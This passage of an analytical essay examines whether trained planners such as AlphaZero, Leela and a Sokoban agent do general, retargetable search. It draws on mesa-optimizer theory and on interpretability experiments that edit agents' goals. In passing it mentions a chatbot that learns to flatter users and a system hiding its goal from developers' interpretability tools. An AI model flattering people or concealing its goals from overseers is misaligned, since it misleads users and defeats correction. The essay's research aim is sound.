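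Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as a mesa-optimizer, with a learned value function that differs slightly from the training reward. Their account makes it unusually clear what an experimenter would have to edit, but it doesn't demonstrate a working edit for a new kind of objective.

### An experiment that changes the objective

The experiments above changed pieces, walls, internal activity and starting states, but all of them evaluated the network against its original objective. An internal version of the retargeting test would slightly edit the network's internals to match a new objective and check whether the network forms a new plan.

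Sokoban is an awkward place to start because the network's first stage is linear, so moving a target's signal there is equivalent to drawing the target on a different square, which only changes the input. Leela's input, by contrast, doesn't include the win condition. A new rule could make stalemating the opponent a win and checkmate only a draw. A simple program can search three moves deep, counting both players' moves, and list positions where one first move forces checkmate on White's second move and a different first move forces stalemate.

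The edit could be a single vector added at one layer, as in Sandmann and colleagues' steering. The experimenters would fit the vector and choose its layer and strength using only positions where White can give stalemate immediately. They would then test it on the positions where stalemate takes two moves by White. The one-move positions specify the new goal but contain no examples of how to plan for it, so success on the two-move positions would have to come from planning that the network already does.

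Several controls are necessary:

- The unedited network should find the checkmates in the test positions. Otherwise its look-ahead may not reach far enough there for any objective.
- Random vectors of the same size, and vectors fitted to arbitrarily chosen moves, show how often a mere disturbance produces the right answer.
- A vector fitted in the same way to immediate checkmates should recover some forgotten puzzles that end in mate on the second move. If it doesn't, the fitting method may be too weak, and a failure with stalemate would mean little.
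- The experimenters should repeat the procedure on a weaker network and set aside the positions that it solves. A simple preference for restricting the enemy king may be enough in those.

To check whether the network has replanned, the experimenters should repeat Jenner and colleagues' tests on the stalemate line with the edit in place, because a new first move alone is not sufficient evidence. If it has, a probe trained on ordinary puzzles should find White's second move in that line, and patching that move's landing square should lower the odds of the new first move. If the first move changes without these two results, the vector has probably changed only which kinds of move the network favours.

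If the vector works on one-move positions but fails on two-move positions, while the checkmate vector passes its own test, that would suggest that the look-ahead develops only lines that are good under the old rule. Alternatively, the network might find the stalemate line and then discard it, as in the forgotten puzzles. Reading the choice of move after each layer would reveal this.

If one vector failed, a larger edit might still work. The next step would be to retrain more and more of the network on the one-move positions, starting with the last layer, until it also solved the two-move positions. How much of the network had to be retrained would measure the entanglement. A network trained from random weights on the same one-move positions would show how much of the success came from the retraining itself.

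## Whether look-ahead over a fixed evaluation counts as general search

Jenner and colleagues claim that Leela's network looks ahead, but they do not call this search, a term they associate with comparing several lines of play. Other researchers define search differently. AlphaZero does search under one well-known definition but does not do general search under another, so the dispute is partly about words and partly about what each definition allows someone to predict.

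### Search as a process and search as a range of goals

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it meets two conditions:

- It searches internally through a space of candidates, such as outputs, policies, plans or strategies.
- It looks for candidates that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system".

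A training procedure is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches for weights that score well. If the model it produces is also an optimizer, it is called a mesa-optimizer. The mesa-objective is the criterion the model uses to choose among its candidates, and it can differ from the training objective. Suppose an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and only a maze with blue doors would show which.

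Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure rather than its behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search. They also concede that nobody has a general and precise definition of an optimizer, which makes it hard to tell whether a given network is one.

Wentworth, in *What’s General-Purpose Search*, describes general-purpose search by its inputs and outputs. It takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad class and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. An outsider can check that the search works by evaluating the plan's consequences, but the search itself may work quite differently. It doesn't have to solve every problem, which would be computationally hopeless, and it doesn't have to gather information, update its model of the world or carry out the plan. Its key property is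 that a user can retarget it by giving it a different goal.

Some readers thought Wentworth's definition too broad. Ivan Vendrov, whose essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) prompted part of Wentworth's, uses "search" for a process that evaluates several candidates and returns the best. He pointed out that Wentworth's definition seems to include Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves systems of linear equations without trying any candidates. Another reader thought the definition would include lookup tables. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems.

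### Selection, control and explicit goals

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the alignment researcher Abram Demski thinks that people use "optimization" for two things. A selection process can try any candidate, gets feedback on each, and has to get only its final choice right. A control process, such as the guidance of a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path on which every decision counts. A chess program is a controller that works by selection, because it plays the game only once but chooses each move by comparing many lines. Demski counts this comparison as selection even when the program scores a line with a rough evaluation instead of its true result.

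A good selection process also involves some control, because it must choose which candidate to evaluate next and can't recover time spent on a bad choice. In AlphaZero, learned move probabilities guide much of the choice of what to evaluate. A new objective therefore causes problems both in scoring candidates and in choosing which ones to score.

Demski's missile also shows that a system can meet one of the two conditions in Hubinger and colleagues' definition without meeting the other. A missile might have a simple world model and an explicit target, and calculate its course from a formula. It would be easy to give a new target, but it would not be an optimizer by their definition because it compares no candidates.

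In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), Demski applies the distinction to trained systems. A mesa-searcher runs an internal optimization algorithm, such as a planner, to achieve an objective. A mesa-controller is any learned system that steers effectively towards an objective, whether it searches, reacts like a thermostat or has memorised what works. In response to an objection that this definition covers every highly competent policy, Demski added that a mesa-controller must not be completely short-sighted.

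### The argument that AlphaZero only plans for one task

The case for calling AlphaZero a task-specific planner is short:

1. General search must serve a wide class of goals.
2. A system with a fixed learned evaluation plans well for only one goal.
3. Therefore such a system is not general search.

The second premise is slightly exaggerated. An evaluation learned for ordinary Nim is right about most positions in the inverted game, and a chess network might handle the stalemate rule well until the endgame. The premise would be more accurate with the wording "one goal and its close relatives", and the conclusion would still follow.

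One objection to the first premise is that whether a process counts as search doesn't depend on how narrow its purpose is. A program that can only find routes to Seattle still searches for them. Hubinger and colleagues take this view of AlphaZero, describing its tree search with learned heuristics as an optimizer. But defining search by process shows only that AlphaZero searches. It has no bearing on the argument's conclusion that this search isn't general.

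The two definitions support different predictions. A system that compares candidates as it acts can find good plans in positions that never came up in training, while one that accepts a wide class of goals can find good plans for new objectives. AlphaZero plans very well in new positions, but the Hex experiments suggest that it would usually fail to find good plans for new objectives.

The usual objection to the second premise is that AlphaZero's search procedure is general and only the evaluation is specific to winning. The same tree search plays chess, shogi and Go, and it would plan selfmates if it were given a network trained for selfmate.

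This is true, but it makes generality too easy to achieve. A one-line program could take a table of $Q^*$ values and a state, and return the action with the highest value. With the right table, it would act optimally for any objective in any environment. It would count as the most general search possible, even though whoever filled in the table did all the planning. A definition by range must therefore limit what a user may supply as the goal. A reasonable limit is a reward function, a goal state or a win condition, which people can usually write down without solving the problem first. An evaluation for selfmate takes a long training run to produce, so supplying one goes far beyond stating the goal.

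A defender of AlphaZero could count self-play training, which worked for all nine of Tomašev and colleagues' chess variants, as part of the system. Wentworth's definition sets no time limit, so search and training together could reasonably be called general within board games. But the retargeting test concerns the system after training ends, and the second premise holds for that system.

### Objective or heuristic?

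Both premises leave open whether the learned evaluation $v$ is the system's objective or only an estimate that helps the system pursue some other objective.

Suppose $v$ is the objective. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' account of a mesa-objective as the criterion for choosing among outputs, since nearly all the numbers that AlphaZero averages in the opening come from $v$. The objective is also explicit, because anyone can read the value output. But then giving the system a new objective means installing a new $v$. The search would work as well for the new objective as it did for the old one, so the second premise would be false.

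With the prize in cell 0 of the corridor and the old values at the leaves, a walker in cell 4 goes right if it searches to depth 3 and left if it searches to depth 4. If the leaf values were part of the objective, these two walkers would have different objectives only because one searches a step further. It is more natural to say that both have the goal of reaching the prize and that the depth-3 walker has a worse estimate of how to get there.

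If $v$ is a heuristic that estimates how the game will end, then AlphaZero's objective is the rule that scores finished games. AlphaZero still meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition, though this explicit objective has almost no influence on its moves in the opening.

Other systems have no such rule. For example, a program could run a value network on the position after each legal move and play the move with the best score, without separately checking for checkmate. This program scores and compares candidates, but if the score is only a heuristic, the program has no explicit representation of what the score estimates, so it does not meet the definition. MuZero is in between, because its search uses learned predictions of reward instead of a written rule.

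It would be inconsistent to call $v$ an explicit objective when arguing that a system is an optimizer, but only a heuristic when arguing that replacing $v$ doesn't retarget the system.

Searches differ in what happens when the evaluation and the goal disagree. A* accepts a state only if it passes the goal check, so a bad heuristic only slows the search. A fixed-depth search weighs leaf values directly against real rewards, so a high enough leaf value determines the choice. Although the evaluation in such a search originated as an estimate, it serves as the objective wherever the search stops early. In the extreme case, given by the shaping theorem with $V^*$ as the potential, an agent that considers only the next shaped reward needs no other objective.

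This also complicates an argument of Demski's. Demski suggests there is little reason to expect a system without an explicit objective to go wrong consistently, since one misplaced habit gives no reason to expect another that serves the same wrong goal. But if a programmer reversed AlphaZero's scoring rule, its value estimates for unfinished games would still favour moves towards ordinary wins. A value function can therefore give behaviour a consistent direction even if nobody can separate the goal in it from the evaluation of positions.

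### Seven systems compared

The first two columns of answers in this table correspond to Hubinger and colleagues' conditions, and the last corresponds to Wentworth's definition.

| System | Compares candidates as it acts? | Represents the objective separately? | Plans well for a new goal without retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search with random playouts | Yes | Yes, as a scoring rule | Yes, but weakly in difficult games |
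| AlphaZero | Yes | Yes, but only for finished games | Only for close relatives of the old goal |
| A* with a pattern database | Yes | Yes, as a goal check | Yes, but often far too slowly |
| A* with a relaxation heuristic | Yes | Yes, as a list of facts | Yes |
| Endgame tablebase | One move ahead at most | No | No |
| Reactive policy with a goal input | No | Yes, as an input | Yes, for goals like those in training |
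| Chess master asked to lose | Yes | Presumably | Yes, but less well than for winning |

If a search evaluates positions by random playouts, a new scoring rule changes every evaluation at once, as in the game models written as code. However, random play in chess would almost never produce a selfmate, so the evaluations would contain little useful information. The search might not find plans that score well, which Wentworth's definition requires.

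An **endgame tablebase** lists the exact result, under best play, of every chess position with only a few pieces left. A program that uses one plays those endings perfectly, so even perfect play isn't evidence of search. Hubinger and colleagues say that a model that stores a separate answer for every input will never be a mesa-optimizer. (A program could still look up the position after each legal move and choose the best, hence the "at most" in the table.) A tablebase for selfmate could be built by the same method, working backwards from finished games, but couldn't be produced from the finished tablebase for ordinary chess.

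Touati and colleagues' forward-backward agents are an example of a reactive policy. If a series of actions counts as a plan, these agents meet Wentworth's definition without any search in Vendrov's sense. AlphaZero searches in Vendrov's sense but doesn't meet Wentworth's definition, so neither definition is a stricter version of the other.

Suppose a chess master and an opponent are both trying to lose, since losing would be easy if the opponent wanted to win. The master's sense of what makes a good position is then as out of date as AlphaZero's value output. But the master can reason that the opponent must run out of harmless moves, look for ways to take those moves away, and judge positions by how many are left. The master has made a new heuristic on the spot by thinking about an easier problem. The master would surely play worse than in an ordinary game, but much better than someone who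 relied on the old instincts.

The master's case shows that a fixed learned evaluation limits a system to one goal only if the system has no other way to produce an evaluation. The second premise needs this condition, and AlphaZero meets it once training is over.

### Why training might produce search that accepts new goals

Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of when training would favour a system that searches. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Training has $P$ bits to spend on an environment with $N$ different situations, each of which needs its own policy. It can spend them on tuning the system's behaviour in each situation, or on building a search that contributes $x$ bits in whatever situation the system meets. If building that search costs $f(x)$ bits, each situation receives

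$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose that $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$. With 20 situations, the best choice is $x = 10$, which gives a total of 505 bits per situation, hardly more than the 500 from tuning alone. With 200 situations, it is best to devote everything to search, which gives 100 bits per situation, compared with 50 from tuning alone. With 2,000 situations, search still gives 100 bits, while tuning gives 5.

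The model assumes that the effort needed to build a search doesn't depend on $N$, and that what training learns about one situation is useless in the others. Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model for such reasons. Another limit, for the present question, is that the situations may all share one objective. Chess has an enormous number of positions but only one win condition, so the model gives a reason to expect search in a chess network, but not search that could work towards selfmate.

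In the argument from compression, Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a system on one long, complicated maze. A list of every turn would be long, while a program that finds a path through any maze could be quite short. If training favours short descriptions, it might produce the general program even though the system is trained only on that maze. Wentworth explains that training might favour short descriptions because a solution that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so it takes up more of the space of possible networks and is easier to find.

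Wentworth's strongest argument for retargetability is recursion, where a search uses itself to solve subproblems. One subroutine that accepts any subgoal is more compact than a separate one for each, and it would have to handle many goals even if the whole system had only one. A reader added that the environment also favours generality, because agents often meet problems whose solutions they couldn't have memorised, and failure can be fatal. Wentworth agreed that this point had been missing.

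### Why it might not

Vendrov's main objection is that the shortest program for a task is often very inefficient to run. Bogosort, for instance, sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is expensive, but gradient descent looks for the best result within a fixed amount of computation, perhaps 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications each. A network that uses some of those steps to compare candidates has fewer left for producing a good first guess. Hubinger and colleagues similarly expect that a penalty on running time would favour working out heuristics in advance. They also point out that gradient descent improves a network gradually, and part of a search algorithm may be useless without the rest.

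Vendrov also doubts that trained networks are compact. If they were, engineers should have been able to shrink the language model GPT-3 by a factor of 10 or 100, but Vendrov's impression in 2022 was that such models lost much of their ability when shrunk beyond a factor of about two. Another commenter replied that even a factor of two is a lot, because it would leave half the directions in the space of weights free.

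Vendrov made an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes, where a network may have no good alternative to search. After reading Wentworth's essay, Vendrov found it substantially more plausible that trained networks contain something like A*, but thought the argument from recursion applied only to recurrent networks, which can run the same step repeatedly.

The Sokoban network meets both conditions, since it is recurrent and its levels vary, and it learned to plan routes. Leela's network looks several moves ahead without being recurrent, so look-ahead doesn't always require recurrence. Neither network is evidence for all of Wentworth's claim, because nobody has shown that either can plan for a new kind of objective.

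The objection about compute is also weaker for language models than it was in 2022, because a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering can try an approach, reject it and try another.

### Degrees of generality

Demski describes a continuum from brute-force search to lookup tables. It passes through search with heuristics, methods such as Newton's that still step through possibilities, methods such as calculus that find a solution directly, and decision trees. Demski sees no need to draw a line on it, because two systems that steer equally well towards a bad outcome are equally worrying. *Searching for Search* (2022) argues that researchers don't really know what search is beyond the standard examples. *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) concludes that looking for search inside networks may be too confused to be worth pursuing.

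The range of goals a system can pursue is a separate scale, and experimenters can measure it without settling what search is. They can compare the system's performance on a new goal with that of a system trained for that goal. In such comparisons, the forward-backward agents reached 81% of TD3's score, while the standard Hex networks lost 300 times in a row at the inverted game. KataGo belongs somewhere between these, because it can play for any komi in a broad range but not for the fewest points.

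Whether a search looks general depends on which goals the experimenters test, so calling it "general" is not very informative unless they specify the class of goals. AlphaZero would look quite general if they tested only small changes to the value of a draw, but no system could do well on every possible objective.

For a specified class, the retargeting test measures how far a system's competence extends, which is what Wentworth's definition concerns. It can't show whether a system meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because the reactive policy passes without searching and AlphaZero fails even though it searches. Only examining the internal process would settle that. A failure also doesn't show which part of the system is responsible. The evaluation may be wrong for the new goal, the move probabilities may have steered the search away from the right plan, or the world model may have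 merged two states that need to be distinguished under the new goal.

Some failures depend on the computing budget, as when A* uses an out-of-date table, so experimenters should run the test with several budgets. If performance on the new goal rises steadily with more search, the trained parts are slowing the system down. If performance stays flat, more search of the same kind probably won't help.

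## Consequences for finding and changing a trained system's goal

Developers may discover only after training that a system has the wrong goal. For example, rewarding answers that users approve of can produce a chatbot that flatters them. The correction could be a small edit if the system stores its goal separately, but if the goal is spread through learned evaluations, it is hard even to work out what the edit should be.

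### Pointing the search at a new target

Wentworth's plan for such an edit, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, relies on very good tools for reading networks. Developers would find the network's internal search and its concept for their target, then point the search at that concept. The plan assumes that training has produced a search that accepts different goals, and that the network has a concept for something worth aiming at, such as what the user intends.

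Wentworth expects the first step to be more like writing the target in the network's own language than choosing from a list of concepts, and guesses that "user intention" will be easier to write than "human values". Developers would probably have to repeat the edit throughout training, starting while the search is only partly formed, so that a system with the wrong goal never has time to develop.

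The method is attractive because it would eliminate the inner alignment problem, which is getting a system to pursue the target its developers chose. Choosing a good target is a separate problem, and Wentworth wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. Either assumption could also fail. Wentworth answers that many rival plans would then be in trouble too, and that a system without retargetable search might not be very dangerous. The second claim looks doubtful if entanglement is common. AlphaZero is superhuman at one objective and can't switch to most others, and a similar system could do damage in a domain with higher stakes than chess.

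Shah prefers plans that still work with poor tools. In debate, for instance, AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides. A debater who can show only that certain neurons are active in its opponent might still reveal that the opponent is thinking about making pathogens. Wentworth's plan can't use such partial information. Shah also doubts that search accounts for most of what capable systems can do. A model limited to $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then its performance depends mostly on how well it generates those plans, and changing the target used to compare them wouldn't change which plans it generates.

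### The Stockfish objection and its replies

One commenter similarly argued that Stockfish's heuristics would be no use if its goal were collecting pawns. Its endgame tables would be useless too, and somebody would probably have to recompute all of them. The commenter expects specialised heuristics to make a system many times faster than a general method would, just as a good sorting algorithm is many times faster than random shuffling. Even a network with a concept of human values would need a lot of further work before it could estimate the long-run effects of its actions on those values.

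The replies in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* make three arguments. One is that the systems posing most of the risk will be very general, so whatever they do must carry over to many tasks. The commenter answered that a general system need not be equally good at everything. People could in principle devote themselves to building large cubes of iron, but they are much better at seeking status. A general AI might likewise be able to pursue human values and still be far better at other things.

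Another reader accepted that a redirected system would be weaker but thought it could still be good enough, because if developers can redirect every relevant system, no stronger rival remains to outcompete the redirected ones. The commenter thought even moderate competition would be a problem, because the gap between redirected systems and their rivals could be as large as the one between support vector machines, an older learning method, and modern deep learning.

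The earlier experiments suggest that the gap depends on how the system was trained. It was as large as a win rate can measure for the standard Hex networks playing the inverted game, but modest for the forward-backward agents, which were trained to handle a wide range of rewards. So it is reasonable to hope that a weaker system will be good enough if it was trained for many goals, but much less reasonable if it was trained for only one.

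A third reader suggested using the tools for diagnosis. If developers can see what a search is aimed at, they can restart training, adjust it, and check the target again before releasing anything. They might not have to repeat the whole run each time, since the target could settle early. This escapes the Stockfish objection, because the new training would produce new heuristics along with the new target. It still requires a target that the tools can read. (It also requires that the system doesn't hide it. One suggestion in the comments is to run the tools almost continuously from the start of training, so that developers see a goal before the system is able to disguise it.)

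### Could someone retarget a human?

Shah expected that retargeting a person wouldn't be easy, even with full knowledge of their brain and the ability to edit it. Wentworth expected that it would be, though the result would be quite unlike a normal human. As evidence, Wentworth cited people's ability to take on arbitrary tasks and work out how to do them. Over a couple of years, one colleague had done jobs such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Wentworth added that most people rarely use this ability and mostly act on stored habits.

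Shah then asked what the edit would remove. Some part of the person decides which task to work on next. If developers could replace that part with a fixed goal and lose nothing, Shah asked, why wouldn't training have done the same, with reward as the fixed goal? Wentworth replied that the edit would change only the outermost goal, and the search would still set its own subgoals.

The list of jobs is good evidence that people can plan for many goals. It is weaker evidence about editing goals, because the colleague was given every task in language and presumably accepted each for the same reasons, such as keeping the job. A person with a new outermost goal would also keep their old habits and sense of which situations are promising.

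### What entanglement predicts

If a system's objective is entangled with its planning, a search for a single stored goal may find nothing, even if the system reliably pursues a goal. The corridor's value table, for example, has no separate entry for the prize.

It also predicts that a partial edit leaves some old preferences in place. One reader of Wentworth's post thought the plan would suit systems in which programmers build the search themselves, since they could pick items in the world model and set their values by hand. If they move the corridor's prize to cell 0 and leave the other values alone, a walker who looks one step ahead now goes left from cell 1 but still goes right from cells 2 to 8. Bellman updates spread the change through the table one cell per round, so a walker in cell 4 starts going left after three rounds, and one in cell 8 after seven. In a large network those updates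 happen through training, so the third prediction is that changing the goal requires more training.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a direct test from 2025 on a transformer agent with about 5 million parameters. The agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft that rewards achievements such as making tools. The experimenter trained probes on the agent's activations to predict what it would do next, such as which item it would gather. These probes were accurate, but no more accurate than probes given only the game's current observation. Adding the probes' vectors to the agent's activations did not make it pursue other goals.

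This agrees with the first prediction, though not conclusively. When the situation makes the next task obvious, probe results can't be used to distinguish a stored goal from a reaction to the situation. The failed steering is better evidence, but it covers only the directions that these probes found. The write-up also cites a 2023 study by Mini and colleagues in which altering a feature inside a maze-solving agent did change where it went. Whether the goal varies during training may matter. A network must represent a target that moves between episodes, as the Sokoban networks do, but the Craftax agent's rewards never changed.

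The experimenter had more success editing the weights. After the agent's original 1 billion training steps, the experimenter trained it for 50 million more with a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows, then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, was enough to match the retrained agent. Copying the sets of weights for two goals together mostly produced an agent that pursued both.

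There are reasons to be cautious about reading this as a compact, replaceable goal. The extra training penalised changes to the weights, which probably helped to concentrate those changes. Every new reward was for something already useful in the ordinary game, so the agent may only have needed to do more of it. According to the write-up, the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals rather than long-range planning that could serve any goal. The experimenter also had to retrain the agent to find out which weights to copy. The result therefore supports the third prediction, though it suggests that the retraining can be short.

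The best evidence for the second prediction is still inverted Hex, where correcting the scoring rule couldn't make up for the old evaluations. Leela's last layers, which discard winning sacrifices that earlier layers found, show how the same thing could happen inside a single network. The third prediction fails for systems that take goals as inputs, at least when those goals resemble the ones in training. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* points out that even in these systems, editing a goal from the inside requires knowing how the agent encodes it.

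### Goals in a prompt

Language models are the most important systems that take goals as inputs, because a user can write almost any goal in a prompt. How far this flexibility extends is disputed. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) proposes that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. On this view, slightly changing the rules of chess should hurt a model's play more than a person's. The theory is hard to test without a measure of similarity, since any success on a strange task could be due to similar tasks in the training data.

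The March 2026 post *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* describes a language model as a large collection of short computations that can feed into one another, and suggests that training may have done most of the optimizing. If so, the model would have no central goal to find, and developers could instead weaken or delete its bad circuits. The post's guess is that a trillion-parameter model has fewer than a quadrillion circuits in total.

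Several readers accepted the description but rejected the conclusion. One asked what it would mean for a circuit that adds numbers to be aligned. Another pointed out that simple circuits can combine into almost any program, so checking them would make a model safe only in familiar situations. A quadrillion circuits form about $5 \times 10^{29}$ pairs, which supports this objection. Others objected that a model can reason over many steps, and the post acknowledges that long chains of thought complicate its picture. Deleting circuits would also work better for stopping a behaviour than for making a model good at a new objective.

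### What training leaves in a language model

Developers commonly train a language model to earn a high reward while staying close to an earlier version of itself, as *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) explains. If $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the earlier version and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to it, the ideal result for a prompt $c$ and an answer $x$ is

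$$p^*(x \mid c) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\,e^{r(c,x)/\beta}.$$

In theory, replacing the old reward $r$ with a new one $r'$ is easy, because it only requires multiplying each answer's probability by $e^{(r'-r)/\beta}$ and rescaling. In practice, somebody has to find the answers that the new reward favours. Suppose the earlier model gave two answers equally often, and the old reward favoured the first by 7 in units of $\beta$. After training on the old reward, the model gives the second answer with a probability of 0.0009. A program that samples answers from this model and keeps the best under the new reward needs about 1,100 samples on average to find the second answer, compared with two from the earlier model.

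One way to avoid this is to leave the reward out of the weights. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement* (2025) keeps the base model fixed and approximates $p^*$ by sampling, so the reward can be changed without fine-tuning the model.

### Critics and step-by-step reward models

The closest relative of AlphaZero's value output is the critic, a learned estimate of the reward to expect. It is less of an obstacle than it might seem. In REINFORCE, a simple and widely used training method, each sampled answer changes the weights in proportion to

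$$(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x \mid c),$$

where $b$ is a baseline that a critic can supply. Because probabilities sum to 1, the average of the gradient term is zero, and any $b$ that doesn't depend on the sampled answer leaves the average update unchanged. If the reward changes, an out-of-date critic makes training noisier without pulling the model towards the old objective. (Methods that use the critic's estimate in place of later rewards don't have this protection.)

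Many developers now train without a critic. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes a common alternative, in which several answers to a prompt are sampled and each answer's baseline is the average reward of the others. If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the baseline is 0 for the first and 1/3 for the rest. These averages change as soon as the reward does, so no old estimate remains.

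Learned evaluations matter more when a system uses them to choose an answer. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes two ways to use rewards without changing the model's weights. Best-of-$N$ samples complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score, so a new scoring rule applies to every candidate. Tree search also has to evaluate unfinished answers, and it can use a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. If the reward model learned to predict whether a step leads to a correct answer, it is a value function for correctness.

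Suppose a teacher asks a language model for a wrong answer to a maths problem that a student might reach through a common mistake. The language model can follow the instruction, but a process reward model trained on correctness would give the mistaken step a low score, and the search would abandon that line of reasoning. Unless the process reward model also takes the instruction into account, the prompt changes the goal of only one of the two learned parts.

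Step-by-step scores can also shape the model during training. In *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), transformers learned from reward alone to gather information. Those rewarded for the final outcome behaved most like an ideal planner that considers all the remaining steps, while those rewarded for immediate progress behaved most like a rule that looks one step ahead. Rewards for each step did not cause this short-sightedness when they took the form of a potential, apart from a small bounded disturbance. Using a process reward model's scores directly as rewards, by contrast, risks confusing reward with value.

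An experimenter could measure how much an old process reward model interferes with a new goal by running three searches on the teacher's request with the same language model and computing budget. One would use the old process reward model, one a process reward model trained for the new goal, and one only a check of finished answers. If the old process reward model did worse than the final check alone, removing it would be an easy improvement, as with the out-of-date A* heuristic in the corridor, which was worse than no heuristic. Comparing the final check alone with the new process reward model would show how much retraining helped.
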